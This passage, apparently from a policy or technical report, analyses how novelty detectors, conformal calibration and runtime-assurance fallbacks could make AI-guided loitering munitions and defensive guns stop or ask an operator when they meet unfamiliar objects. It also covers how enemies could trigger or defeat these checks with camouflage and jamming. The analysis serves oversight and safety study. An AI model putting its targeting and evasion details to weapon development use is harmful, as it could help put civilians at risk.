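Designers can also train several networks on the same task and score how much their predictions differ. Entropy, the quantity in the table, measures how spread out a prediction is. If two networks both give 50% to "launcher" and 50% to "lorry", each prediction has an entropy of one bit, and so does their average. The score is zero because the predictions match, although both are uncertain. If one network gives 100% to "launcher" and the other gives 100% to "lorry", each prediction has zero entropy but their average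 has one bit, so the score is one.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) tested this idea by showing letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. The networks disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit and agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Ensembles therefore have the same weakness with lookalikes. Li and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that as the amount of familiar training data grows, the networks converge on the same answers and disagree less, even though novel objects are as common as before. The munition would also have to run every network on every frame.

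A reconstruction detector works on the image itself. Cai and Koutsoukos trained a network called a variational autoencoder to compress and rebuild familiar camera images, assuming it would rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. An autoencoder can miss novel images that are easy to rebuild, such as a plain object against a plain background. Cai and Koutsoukos also trained a second kind of network to map all familiar images close to a single point, and used an image's distance from that point as its novelty score.

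Density models estimate how probable an image is among familiar ones, which seems to be the most direct way to measure novelty. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that these probabilities alone could not identify unfamiliar inputs. The models seemed to capture the images' low-level statistics more than their meaning.

Li and colleagues explain part of the problem with a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs cluster around 0 and novel ones around 2, with the same spread. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly rates −2 and 2 as equally strange, although nearly all inputs near 2 are novel and nearly all inputs near −2 are familiar. The ideal score would compare an input's probability among novel inputs with its probability among familiar ones. A density model supplies only the second probability, and nobody knows the first for the inputs a weapon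 might encounter.

One response is to collect examples of novel objects and train the model to reject them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network learned to reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a munition to reject tractors would probably help it reject other farm machinery, but wouldn't help much with ambulances or fire engines.

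### Detectors for single objects

All these scores were first used in whole-image classification, where each image gets one score. A munition needs a score for each vehicle, because an unfamiliar truck can appear in familiar terrain.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) adapts the Mahalanobis distance to this task in a method called PLUM. PLUM takes the features inside each box from the last layer before the network specializes in its known classes, since later layers may discard the features that distinguish an unknown object. It then compares the box's distance only with those of familiar boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. In one example, an object detector labelled a giraffe a horse with 96% confidence. PLUM ranked the giraffe among the most unusual 0.2% of comparable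 boxes, while it rated a real horse as quite ordinary. It failed to flag a zebra that resembled a horse.

The comparison by size is important for a munition because its target fills only a few pixels at first and then grows. Lee, Park and Kang set a single threshold that flagged 5% of familiar boxes overall. In everyday photographs, the rate ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% depending on the box's size and position, and in driving scenes it reached 36.6%. With PLUM, no group exceeded 7.5%. A munition with one threshold could therefore raise frequent false alarms at long range and almost none close in, even if its overall false alarm rate were the intended 5%.

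PLUM's scores can reflect the scene as well as the object. In one of the four dataset pairings tested, they also differed noticeably between boxes of empty background. A flag might therefore mean that the valley is unfamiliar, even though the launcher in it is ordinary.

*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) instead uses a second model to check the object detector's label. SAM3 is a large general-purpose model that finds objects matching a text prompt. If the detector labels an elephant "cow", the method prompts SAM3 with "cow" and flags the object if SAM3 finds no cow in roughly the same place. The novelty score is, in effect, one minus SAM3's highest confidence in a matching object there.

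This method tests whether two models agree on a label, not whether an object resembles the training data. That could suit a commander, because a launcher in unfamiliar paint would pass if SAM3 still recognized it as a launcher, and the mission would not lose a valid target. However, Görnhardt and colleagues tested it on everyday photographs and driving scenes, so it is unclear how well SAM3 can identify military vehicles, and both models might give the drilling truck the same wrong label.

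The check is also too slow to run on every frame. It takes about 0.1 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor, while the camera delivers a frame every 0.033 seconds, so even with that hardware the munition could check only about one frame in three. The method works less well on small or dark objects, and many targets at long range look small or dark.

### Detectors that compare images with words

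SAM3-O2D2 is part of a wider shift towards models that link images and language, of which CLIP is the best known. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that such models have one network for images and another for text, which developers train together on hundreds of millions of captioned images so that a picture and its description receive similar lists of numbers. A designer can then describe the known classes in words without collecting training images from the place where the system will operate, which would be useful for a weapon sent to a new theatre at short notice.

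The simplest version is maximum concept matching, which *ClusterMine* (2025) describes as Hendrycks and Gimpel's score with image-text similarities in place of the logits. It has the same weakness, because if the only available names are "launcher" and "tank", softmax has to divide all the probability between them.

Newer methods add negative labels, the names of things outside the known classes. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting score as the model's confidence that the image belongs to a known class. Let K be the sum of exp(similarity) over the known names and N the same sum over the negative labels. In its basic form, the novelty score is N / (K + N). If an image of a truck matches "drilling rig" much better than "launcher", N is much larger than K and the novelty score approaches one.

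The choice of negative labels determines what the detector can catch. *NegAS* (2026), which applies the idea to object detection, has a language model propose labels and keeps those least similar to the known classes, discarding close ones such as "school bus" and "sofa" to avoid overlap. A weapon would need the close labels, because the civilian vehicles most dangerous to misidentify are those that resemble military ones. A designer would have to put "drilling truck" and "crane lorry" back on the list by hand and accept more false alarms on real launchers.

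These detectors also measure familiarity against words, not against the recognition model's training data. CLIP may easily match a snow-covered launcher to "launcher" while the munition's recognition model, which has never trained on snow, misjudges it. An enemy also has good reason to alter images to deceive the model, but *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this line of work mainly addresses ordinary unfamiliarity, not such attacks.

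### Conformal calibration

None of these scores has a natural threshold. An energy score of −7, for example, is meaningful only in comparison with other energy scores. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. This is fine for comparing methods, but in a deployed system it causes many false alarms because the detector flags the other 5%.

Conformal calibration offers a more principled way to choose. The designer sets aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training the model or the detector, and records their novelty scores. For each new input, the detector then calculates a p-value:

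p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few familiar inputs looked this strange. The detector flags the input if p is at or below a chosen level, such as 1%.

If n = 999, the denominator is 1,000, so p is at most 1% when no more than nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. The detector therefore flags an input that ranks among the ten strangest of the thousand. A familiar input, drawn in the same way as the calibration inputs, is equally likely to take any of the thousand ranks, so its chance of being flagged is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower that chance.

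This argument holds for any distribution of scores, provided the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the thousand, including the new one, is equally likely. The designer does need enough data. With 50 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p is 1/51, or about 2%, so a detector set to 1% would never raise a flag.

The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn. A real munition carries only one set, and its rate may be higher or lower. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a known result that gives the exact distribution of this rate if the inputs are independent and the scores continuous. For n = 999 and a 1% level, the distribution is Beta(10, 990), which puts the rate between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. Bates and colleagues also show how to raise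 the p-values slightly so that the guarantee holds for a given calibration set with, say, 90% confidence, but the detector then catches fewer novel inputs.

The guarantee limits the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. Suppose a designer replaces the novelty score with a random number. Calibration still works, and the detector flags 1% of familiar inputs as promised, but it also flags only 1% of novel inputs and misses the other 99%. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) that the guarantee is a property of the calibration procedure, not the detector. A contractor could therefore truthfully report a proven 1% false alarm rate for a detector that cannot tell novel inputs from familiar ones.

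Even the false alarm guarantee assumes that the calibration images are exchangeable with the new ones, which is a fragile assumption for a weapon. If the calibration images come from a desert test range in summer, images of the same vehicles on a grey winter morning are not exchangeable with them. The detector may flag nearly all of the winter images, and this may be the right response, but the 1% figure no longer applies. Calibrating separately for different conditions, as PLUM does for box sizes, helps somewhat but requires more data. PLUM's eight groups would need 7,992 calibration boxes to give each group 999. Lee, Park and Kang acknowledge that their own calibration boxes, which come from training images, may not be exchangeable with new ones.

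### Six hundred chances to be wrong

A 1% false alarm rate applies to each frame, so false alarms accumulate over an engagement. If an engagement lasts 20 seconds and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector examines 600 frames and raises six false alarms on average, even if everything in view is familiar. If it tests five vehicles in every frame, it runs 3,000 tests and raises thirty. At the customary 5% level, a single vehicle would produce thirty. A munition that broke off at the first alarm would almost never complete an attack.

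The average of six false flags per engagement holds whether or not the frames resemble one another, but the share of engagements with at least one false flag depends on how similar the frames are. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in an engagement would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%. If all 600 frames were identical, 99% of engagements would have no flags and 1% would have 600. Real video lies between these two cases, and the designer has to know where in order to predict how often the munition will stop for no reason.

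One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the frames. To keep the chance of any false flag in the engagement below 1%, the designer could set the level for each frame at 1% / 600, or about 0.0017%. This works however much the frames resemble one another, as long as each frame on its own is exchangeable with the calibration frames. But p can only get that low with at least 59,999 calibration frames, and with that minimum the detector would flag only frames stranger than all of them, so it would miss many novel vehicles.

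### Combining frames

A better approach is to accumulate evidence across frames, since a truly novel vehicle should keep looking strange. Cai and Koutsoukos also argue for this, warning that a detector relying on a single p-value can be oversensitive and raise so many false alarms that the system cannot operate.

The simplest rule, waiting for three flags in a row, works well only if false flags on familiar frames are independent. The chance of three consecutive false flags at any given point would then be one in a million, and the chance of seeing them anywhere in 600 frames would be about 0.06%. But consecutive frames are 33 milliseconds apart and show nearly the same thing. A glint of sunlight on a windscreen can last a third of a second, or about ten frames. Suppose, as a rough model, that the video consists of 60 blocks of ten near-identical frames, and that each block has a 1% chance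 of looking strange. A block that triggers one flag then triggers ten, so the three-in-a-row rule filters out nothing, and the chance of a false alarm during the engagement is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

More sophisticated rules use the p-values themselves. Cai and Koutsoukos multiply a term for each frame, which with one choice of setting is 0.5 / √p. A frame with p = 0.01 multiplies the running product by 5, so three in a row take it from 1 to 125. A frame with p = 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a frame with p = 1 halves it. Statisticians call this product a martingale because its expected value on familiar data stays at its starting value of 1. If the p-values are independent and uniformly spread between 0 and 1, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the engagement lasts.

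The rule responds more slowly after a stretch of familiar ground, because the total typically shrinks by almost a fifth with each familiar frame. After ten seconds it has fallen to around 10⁻²⁵, and it would then need 39 consecutive frames at p = 0.01, or 1.3 seconds of video, to reach 100. Designers can restart the total or use only a short window of frames, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

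The p-values are also dependent in a subtler way, because they all rely on the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be unusually low, every new frame looks a little too strange and the errors accumulate. Bates and colleagues proved that this makes Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, invalid even when the frames are otherwise independent. With 999 calibration frames and 600 new ones, their large-sample formula gives a false alarm rate of about 10% instead of the intended 5%. They found that another standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, remains valid under this particular dependence. But it needs all the p-values at once, and a munition has to decide while the frames are still arriving. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that versions for sequential data are more conservative in practice.

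Correlated frames are a problem that existing theory only partly solves. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof that conformal guarantees survive many kinds of dependence with a penalty added to the error rate. How much this helps depends on the size of the penalty relative to the allowed error rate. One extra percentage point matters little if the allowed false alarm rate is 10%, but it doubles a rate of 1%.

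### Calibrating on whole engagements

Designers can avoid much of this trouble by treating each flight, rather than each frame, as one data point. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes data that depend on time order from data that come in groups, such as several measurements from each of many patients. Measurements from one patient are related, but the patients themselves can be exchangeable. Frames and flights could work the same way if the designer gives each flight a single score and compares it with the scores of earlier flights.

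*Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents* (2026) sets its alarm in this spirit, for AI agents that interpret images of the Earth. The monitor puts six fixed prompts to a vision-language model about each image and treats inconsistent answers as evidence of trouble, much as an ensemble treats disagreement. It adds up this evidence with a rule known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

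new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + evidence from this frame − 0.25)

The subtraction brings the total back down after an isolated odd image, so it builds up only when odd images persist. Since the total cannot fall below zero, a long stretch of familiar images does not delay detection as it does with the martingale. The developers simulated many runs without faults, recorded the highest total in each, and set the alarm at about 14.5, the level that 95% of those runs stayed below. The intended false alarm rate is therefore 5% per run, however many images a run contains.

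For the munition, a designer could record familiar flights, take the highest total from each and put those numbers into the conformal formula. A 1% false alarm rate per engagement would then need at least 99 flights, however correlated the frames within each flight were. But a flight costs far more to record than a frame, and the recorded flights must be exchangeable with the next one in combat. If all 99 were flown over the same range in one sunny week, the threshold would be reliable only for that range in those conditions.

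Accumulating evidence over several frames does not always help much. *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for software that locates objects in three dimensions, compared decisions based on one frame with decisions based on up to eight. At a threshold that caught 95% of target cases, the false alarm rate fell only from 82.6% to 77.4%. Eight frames may contain little more information than one.

Waiting also uses up distance, about 28 metres every second for a munition travelling at 100 kilometres an hour. In simulated braking tests, Cai and Koutsoukos detected unfamiliar rain effects in under a second. That would be early enough at the start of a 20-second engagement but too late just before impact. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) shortened the delay for software that predicts trajectories, at the same or a lower false alarm rate.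 Its CUSUM monitor uses a different threshold for each mode, or typical pattern, of the software's prediction errors. If a munition's novelty scores also behave differently during its search and its final dive, a designer could set a separate threshold for the dive, when a flag must come quickly to leave time to turn away.

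## What happens after a flag: terminating or asking the operator

What a weapon can do after a flag depends on how far the attack has gone. A flag half a second before impact is useless, because the munition can no longer turn away. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an "operating state" as a variable that reflects the status of the system, and a "state transition matrix" as a description of how the system can move from one state to another. Testers must look for new states when the software changes. The directive does not list any states, but five cover most attacks.

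| State | What the weapon is doing | What "terminate" can mean | What stopping costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Scanning an area with no target selected | Leave the area, land or ditch | Search time |
| Track | Following one candidate | Drop the track and resume the search | Possibly the only sighting of a real target |
| Commit | Aiming or manoeuvring to attack a selected target | Cancel the attack and keep the warhead safe | A good firing position |
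| Release | Firing, launching, or arming the warhead and starting a dive | Hold further shots, and redirect or destroy a missile that can still receive commands | Ammunition |
| Terminal flight | Covering the last stretch to the target | Turn away, fly to a harmless point or self-destruct | Usually the munition, and possibly damage where it falls |

The order of steps varies between weapons. A crew launches a loitering munition before it searches for a target, so its "release" is the start of the dive. For a gun, each round fired is a new release.

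### The last point of termination

A loitering munition can still be stopped late in an attack, in time to spare the target. AeroVironment advertises that the "wave-off" feature of its Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition, lets the operator call off an attack during the final approach and then attack again. Israel's Harop can also break off a dive and go back to circling.

The loitering munition in the earlier example flies about 28 metres every second. If turning away takes two seconds, its last point of termination is about 56 metres from the target. Asking an operator takes longer. Suppose the image needs one second to reach the operator, the operator needs eight seconds to decide, and the reply takes another second. With the two-second turn, the flag must come at least 12 seconds before impact, or about 330 metres out. If it comes between 330 and 56 metres out, the munition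 can terminate but has no time to ask, and inside 56 metres it can do neither.

Missiles vary in whether they can abandon an attack after launch. The Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile, compares an infrared image of the target area with a stored picture as it arrives. If it cannot find the target and the risk of collateral damage is high, it flies to a crash point that the mission planners chose beforehand. It can therefore terminate an engagement in the last phase of flight, although it is looking for one fixed target rather than choosing among vehicles. A homing missile with no such routine, data link or self-destruct command cannot stop after launch, so it has to pass every check before release to comply with the directive.

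The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. It can stop firing at once, but if the rounds take perhaps 1.5 seconds to reach the target, about 110 are already in the air. The version that protects land bases uses rounds that destroy themselves in flight, which reduces the danger to people on the ground but not to anyone in the targeted aircraft.

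Ground vehicles can stop most easily. THeMIS, an Estonian tracked robot that can carry a machine gun, can hold its fire, brake within a few metres and wait an hour for instructions. Waiting is risky, though, because the enemy can walk up to a stationary robot. In 2022 a Russian think tank offered a reward of one million roubles for a captured THeMIS.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Aircraft engineers organise this kind of fallback with a standard method called runtime assurance. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system in normal conditions. When a monitor detects that the system is about to become unsafe, a switch gives control to a simple controller that engineers have verified thoroughly. Lui Sha and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early form, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The standards body ASTM International published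 a version for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021.

The hard part is switching to the simple controller early enough. Let S be the set of safe states, and let R be the smaller set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system inside S. The monitor has to switch while the system is still in R, so at each cycle it checks whether one more cycle under the complex controller could take the system out of R, and switches if so.

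The American F-16 fighter has a system of this type that prevents crashes into the ground. It continually predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a terrain map. When the aircraft is about to lose the ability to clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until nearly the last moment so that it does not interfere with pilots flying low on purpose.

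For the munition, the complex controller would be the recognition model and the software that guides the attack. The simple controller could stop the dive, make the warhead safe, climb to 300 metres and circle inside the box. This routine has no learned parts, so engineers could test it thoroughly even if they could never verify the recognition model. The edge of R is then the last point at which the munition can terminate the attack.

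The monitor is harder to carry over from the F-16, where it relies on position, speed and a map. Under F3269, the monitor, the switch and the recovery routine must all meet a high standard of assurance, which allows the complex part to fall short of it. A clock or a geofence can probably meet that standard. A novelty detector relies on statistical inference about images, usually using features that the recognition model learned, so using one as the monitor puts the least verifiable component where the architecture needs a trusted one.

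### Whether breaking off is safe

Runtime assurance also assumes that the simple controller has somewhere safe to take the system. Level flight at a decent height is safe for an F-16's pilot and for everyone below. But a munition that breaks off an attack still carries explosives and has a limited battery, so it must eventually land, crash or blow up. Planners can choose an empty field for this, as they do for a Storm Shadow, but there may be people in the field by the time the munition arrives. For most attacks on a distant target, this is still much less dangerous than striking an unidentified vehicle.

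Defensive weapons are different because holding fire can also cost lives. Suppose an unfamiliar object approaches a ship at 300 metres a second, and the ship's gun can engage it from 1.5 kilometres, which leaves five seconds to act. Sailors may die if the gun holds fire and the object is a missile, and aircrew may die if the gun fires and the object is a friendly aircraft. Neither action keeps the system in a safe state, so the designer cannot use runtime assurance to decide which controller should have control.

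Firing is not always safer for the ship's own side either. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

Designers can make the dilemma less severe by giving the ship other defences, so that the crew can release chaff, jam the incoming missile's seeker or turn the ship while the gun holds fire. But the gun is often the last layer of defence. Stopping it then shifts the risk to the people it protects, and someone has to compare that risk with the risk of continuing to fire.

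### Chow's rule

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out how to make such a comparison in papers published in 1957 and 1970. Chow was concerned with machines that read printed characters and could either name a character or reject it for a person to check. The best policy is to choose whichever action has the lower expected cost. For a weapon, let e be the estimated probability that an attack would be an error, L the cost of that error, and c the cost of the cheapest alternative, either stopping or asking. The weapon should engage only if:

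e × L < c

Suppose a wrong strike does 1,000 units of harm, stopping does 20, and asking a well-informed operator does 5, mostly through delay. The weapon should engage only if e, the probability that the strike is wrong, is below 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%. Above that, it should ask. The units are arbitrary, but choosing the ratios is a moral and military judgement that a programmer should not make.

When the radio link fails, the rule lets the weapon attack at a higher e. It can no longer ask the operator, so the alternative with the smallest loss is stopping, at 20 units, and the limit on e rises from 0.5% to 2%. At e = 1%, the weapon asks if it has a link and attacks if it does not, so an enemy could cause an attack by jamming the link. Under the directive, however, a weapon that needs operator input must obtain it or terminate. A designer can meet this requirement by setting the limit as though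 the link worked and treating an unanswered question as an order to stop. At e = 1%, this means a loss of 20 units instead of an average of 10 from attacking, but jamming no longer leads the weapon to attack when it would otherwise have asked.

Chow's proof assumes that the probabilities are correct, and they are least likely to be correct for novel inputs. Engineers check a model's probabilities against labelled examples, and consider it well calibrated if, for instance, it is right about 98% of the time when it gives a probability of 98%. That check covers only inputs like the examples. The model might give the civilian drilling truck a 99.8% probability of being a launcher, so e is 0.2% and the expected cost of attacking is 2 units. That is below 5, so the rule allows the strike, even though the true probability of error is 100%.

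A novelty detector can supply part of the missing probability. Suppose that 2% of the objects the munition tracks are novel, that half of these are forbidden targets, and that the detector flags 60% of novel objects and 1% of familiar ones. After a flag, the chance that the object is novel is:

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 55%

After a flag, the chance of error is more than a quarter, so the munition should certainly not attack. Without a flag, the chance that the object is novel falls to about 0.8%. Half of that, plus the model's own 0.2%, gives an error probability of 0.6%, which is above the limit, so the munition should still ask the operator. But if only 0.5% of tracked objects are novel, the error probability without a flag is about 0.3% and the munition should attack. The decision depends on how often novel objects appear in a particular war zone, which nobody knows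 beforehand and which the enemy can change.

### Silence from the operator

Asking an operator avoids some of these calculations, but only if the operator can answer. The directive lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, so designers have to plan for a lost link. Even the 2012 rule against selecting new targets without a link, which the Department of Defense later dropped, allowed a weapon to finish attacking a target an operator had already selected.

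A weapon with a veto design announces its next action and goes ahead unless an operator objects, while one with a consent design stops unless an operator approves. Supervised defensive guns generally use a veto design because they have only seconds to act. However, the 2023 wording requires consent once a weapon can no longer complete the engagement as intended. A gun could use the veto design in ordinary engagements and switch to consent after a flag, which in a five-second engagement would nearly always mean ceasing fire.

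The consent design also needs a deadline. With the times assumed above, the operator's answer must reach the munition at least two seconds before impact, or the munition has to turn away. The munition could instead leave the dive as soon as it requests consent and circle until the answer arrives. This removes the time pressure but may let a moving target escape.

A more reliable link makes it easier to reach the operator after a flag. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits range and can snag or break. Alternatively, a programme can leave out the option to ask the operator, because a weapon that always terminates the engagement after a flag would satisfy this requirement in the directive.

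### What the operator needs to see

An operator improves the decision only by having information that the weapon lacks. Consider an attack with an estimated error probability of 5%. Using the values above, the average loss is 50 units from attacking and 20 from stopping. Asking loses 5 units plus the harm from any wrong target the operator approves. If the operator approves one in ten wrong targets, the average loss from asking is 5 + 0.1 × 50, or 10 units, which makes it the best choice. If the operator sees only a blurred picture labeled "launcher" and approves nine in ten, the loss is 50 units, the same as from attacking. If the operator approves more than three in ten, asking is worse than stopping, even before counting the valid targets that the operator rejects.

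The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, and give "transparent feedback on system status". A flag is arguably part of that status. But these rules don't require the interface to show evidence from outside the weapon, so an interface that clearly displayed the weapon's own mistaken conclusion would comply.

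For the drilling truck, a useful query would show the whole scene as well as the cropped vehicle, include a warning that the object looks unlike the training data, and hide the label "launcher" until the operator had formed a view. It would also include information the munition lacks, such as footage from a second drone, a list of protected sites or a report from troops nearby. An operator could hardly check a list and call someone in eight seconds, though that may be enough time to recognise a familiar vehicle.

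### The Patriot and the Tornado

In 2003 a US Army Patriot missile crew had more time than that and still shot down a friendly aircraft. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, in the first days of the Iraq war, their missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The Patriot system had wrongly identified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed their own battery was under attack.

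The operators lacked two sources of information that could have corrected the mistake. The Tornado carried equipment that answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that this equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working. The battery was also operating in autonomous mode, which here means that it was cut off from the wider air-defence network, not that it fired without people. FlightGlobal also reported that vital parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf and that its operators were newly trained.

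The British Board of Inquiry found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered models from around the world and not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Waiting a few seconds might have saved the crew, though it would have been frightening for operators who thought a missile was coming at them.

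The US and British governments emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Board's contributory factors also include the rules of engagement, crew training and the battery's isolation (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*). These accounts are compatible. If the crew did follow procedure, the case is more worrying for the operator branch, because people controlled the decision and had almost nothing to base it on except the computer's error.

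A novelty detector might not have helped, because the Tornado's flight path fell within the system's criteria and so was not unusual by that standard.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders ordered the launchers to a ready state, intending only to prepare them, but the battery was set to fire automatically and the missiles launched at once. The order took the weapon from track to release, when the commanders thought they were still one step short of release. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, aided by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

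### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the tail to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

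In most rounds, participants then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could switch their answer, and did so 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as people with a little knowledge of AI trusting it too much.

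The curve is suggestive, but switching was not always a mistake, because half of the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to welcome advice from anyone.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed both problems. They ran the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Among trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores,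 the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The study reports a much higher rate for the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, which occurred in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. This figure is doubtful because the comparison seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice. That gives about 519 trials, and the comparison has 516. A cadet who was right from the start and stayed right would then count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

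People can reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

The cadets' results are mildly encouraging for weapons that seek operator input. Training may have made the cadets more careful than the public, although they also volunteered for the study, were better at the task to begin with and took part three years later. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when the researchers described it as still in testing. A warning that "this object is outside what the model was tested on" might therefore make operators more sceptical.

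But the participants had an easier task than an operator answering a real query would, and they were not under fire. They gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas an operator who receives a picture labelled "launcher" sees the machine's answer first. The design also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An operator would make this error by assuming that a munition that raised no flag must be attacking the right vehicle. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, so operators may check a very good recognition model less carefully on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

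### Stopping by default and the enemy's response

The main argument for stopping by default is that nobody can reverse a mistaken strike, such as one on an ambulance, whereas a commander who loses a valid target can often find it again or send another munition. Stopping is also the action that engineers can verify, and it does not depend on a radio link or on an operator's judgement under pressure.

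The military objection is that an enemy would learn to cause the stops. Cheap measures such as unusual paint, netting or a tarpaulin over a launcher might be enough to trigger the detector, and a cheap jammer could turn every request for operator input into a termination. The directive requires weapons to function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries", and minimizing failure does not mean never engaging. The White House memorandum adds a newer argument by telling agencies to ensure that no adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. The passage seems to be about suppliers and cyber-attacks, but a critic could argue that any enemy able to trigger a stop with paint has that capability.

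How much enemy camouflage matters depends on how often it ends attacks on valid targets. If it ends 30% of them early, and each termination uses up a munition, ten completed strikes take about 14 launches. A military could accept that. If it ends 90% of them, ten completed strikes take 100 launches, and commanders would probably switch the detector off.

Terminating an attack need not end the mission, even if an enemy has disguised a launcher to trigger the flag. A munition that can be waved off can circle and look again from another angle, or report the suspicious object so that a person can examine it. Strange netting may then draw attention to the launchers it covers. Ignoring flags would not make the weapon safe from such tricks, because paint that makes a launcher unfamiliar also makes the recognition model's answer unreliable. If the weapon carries on regardless, the enemy can try to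 provoke a strike on civilians or on the attacker's own troops. These arguments apply well to a loitering munition with fuel to spare, but little to a missile that cannot turn back and hardly at all to a gun with five seconds to save a ship.

The 2023 text makes no exception for such a gun, but a commander can define the intended limits so that they depend less on recognition. If the commander's stated intention is to fire at anything that approaches the ship above a certain speed, on certain bearings, while friendly aircraft are under orders to stay out, an unfamiliar object that meets those conditions is within the limits. The gun can complete the engagement, and the text does not require it to stop. This is a reasonable way to defend a ship, but it depends on friendly and civilian aircraft never flying like a threat, and the Tornado did fly like one as it came in to land at its own base.

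## How often current detectors catch unfamiliar inputs

Researchers test a novelty detector by mixing familiar images with novel ones and checking how well its novelty score separates them. They usually report two numbers, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random novel image scores higher than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of novel images that the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar images and falsely flags the other 5%, so lower is better.

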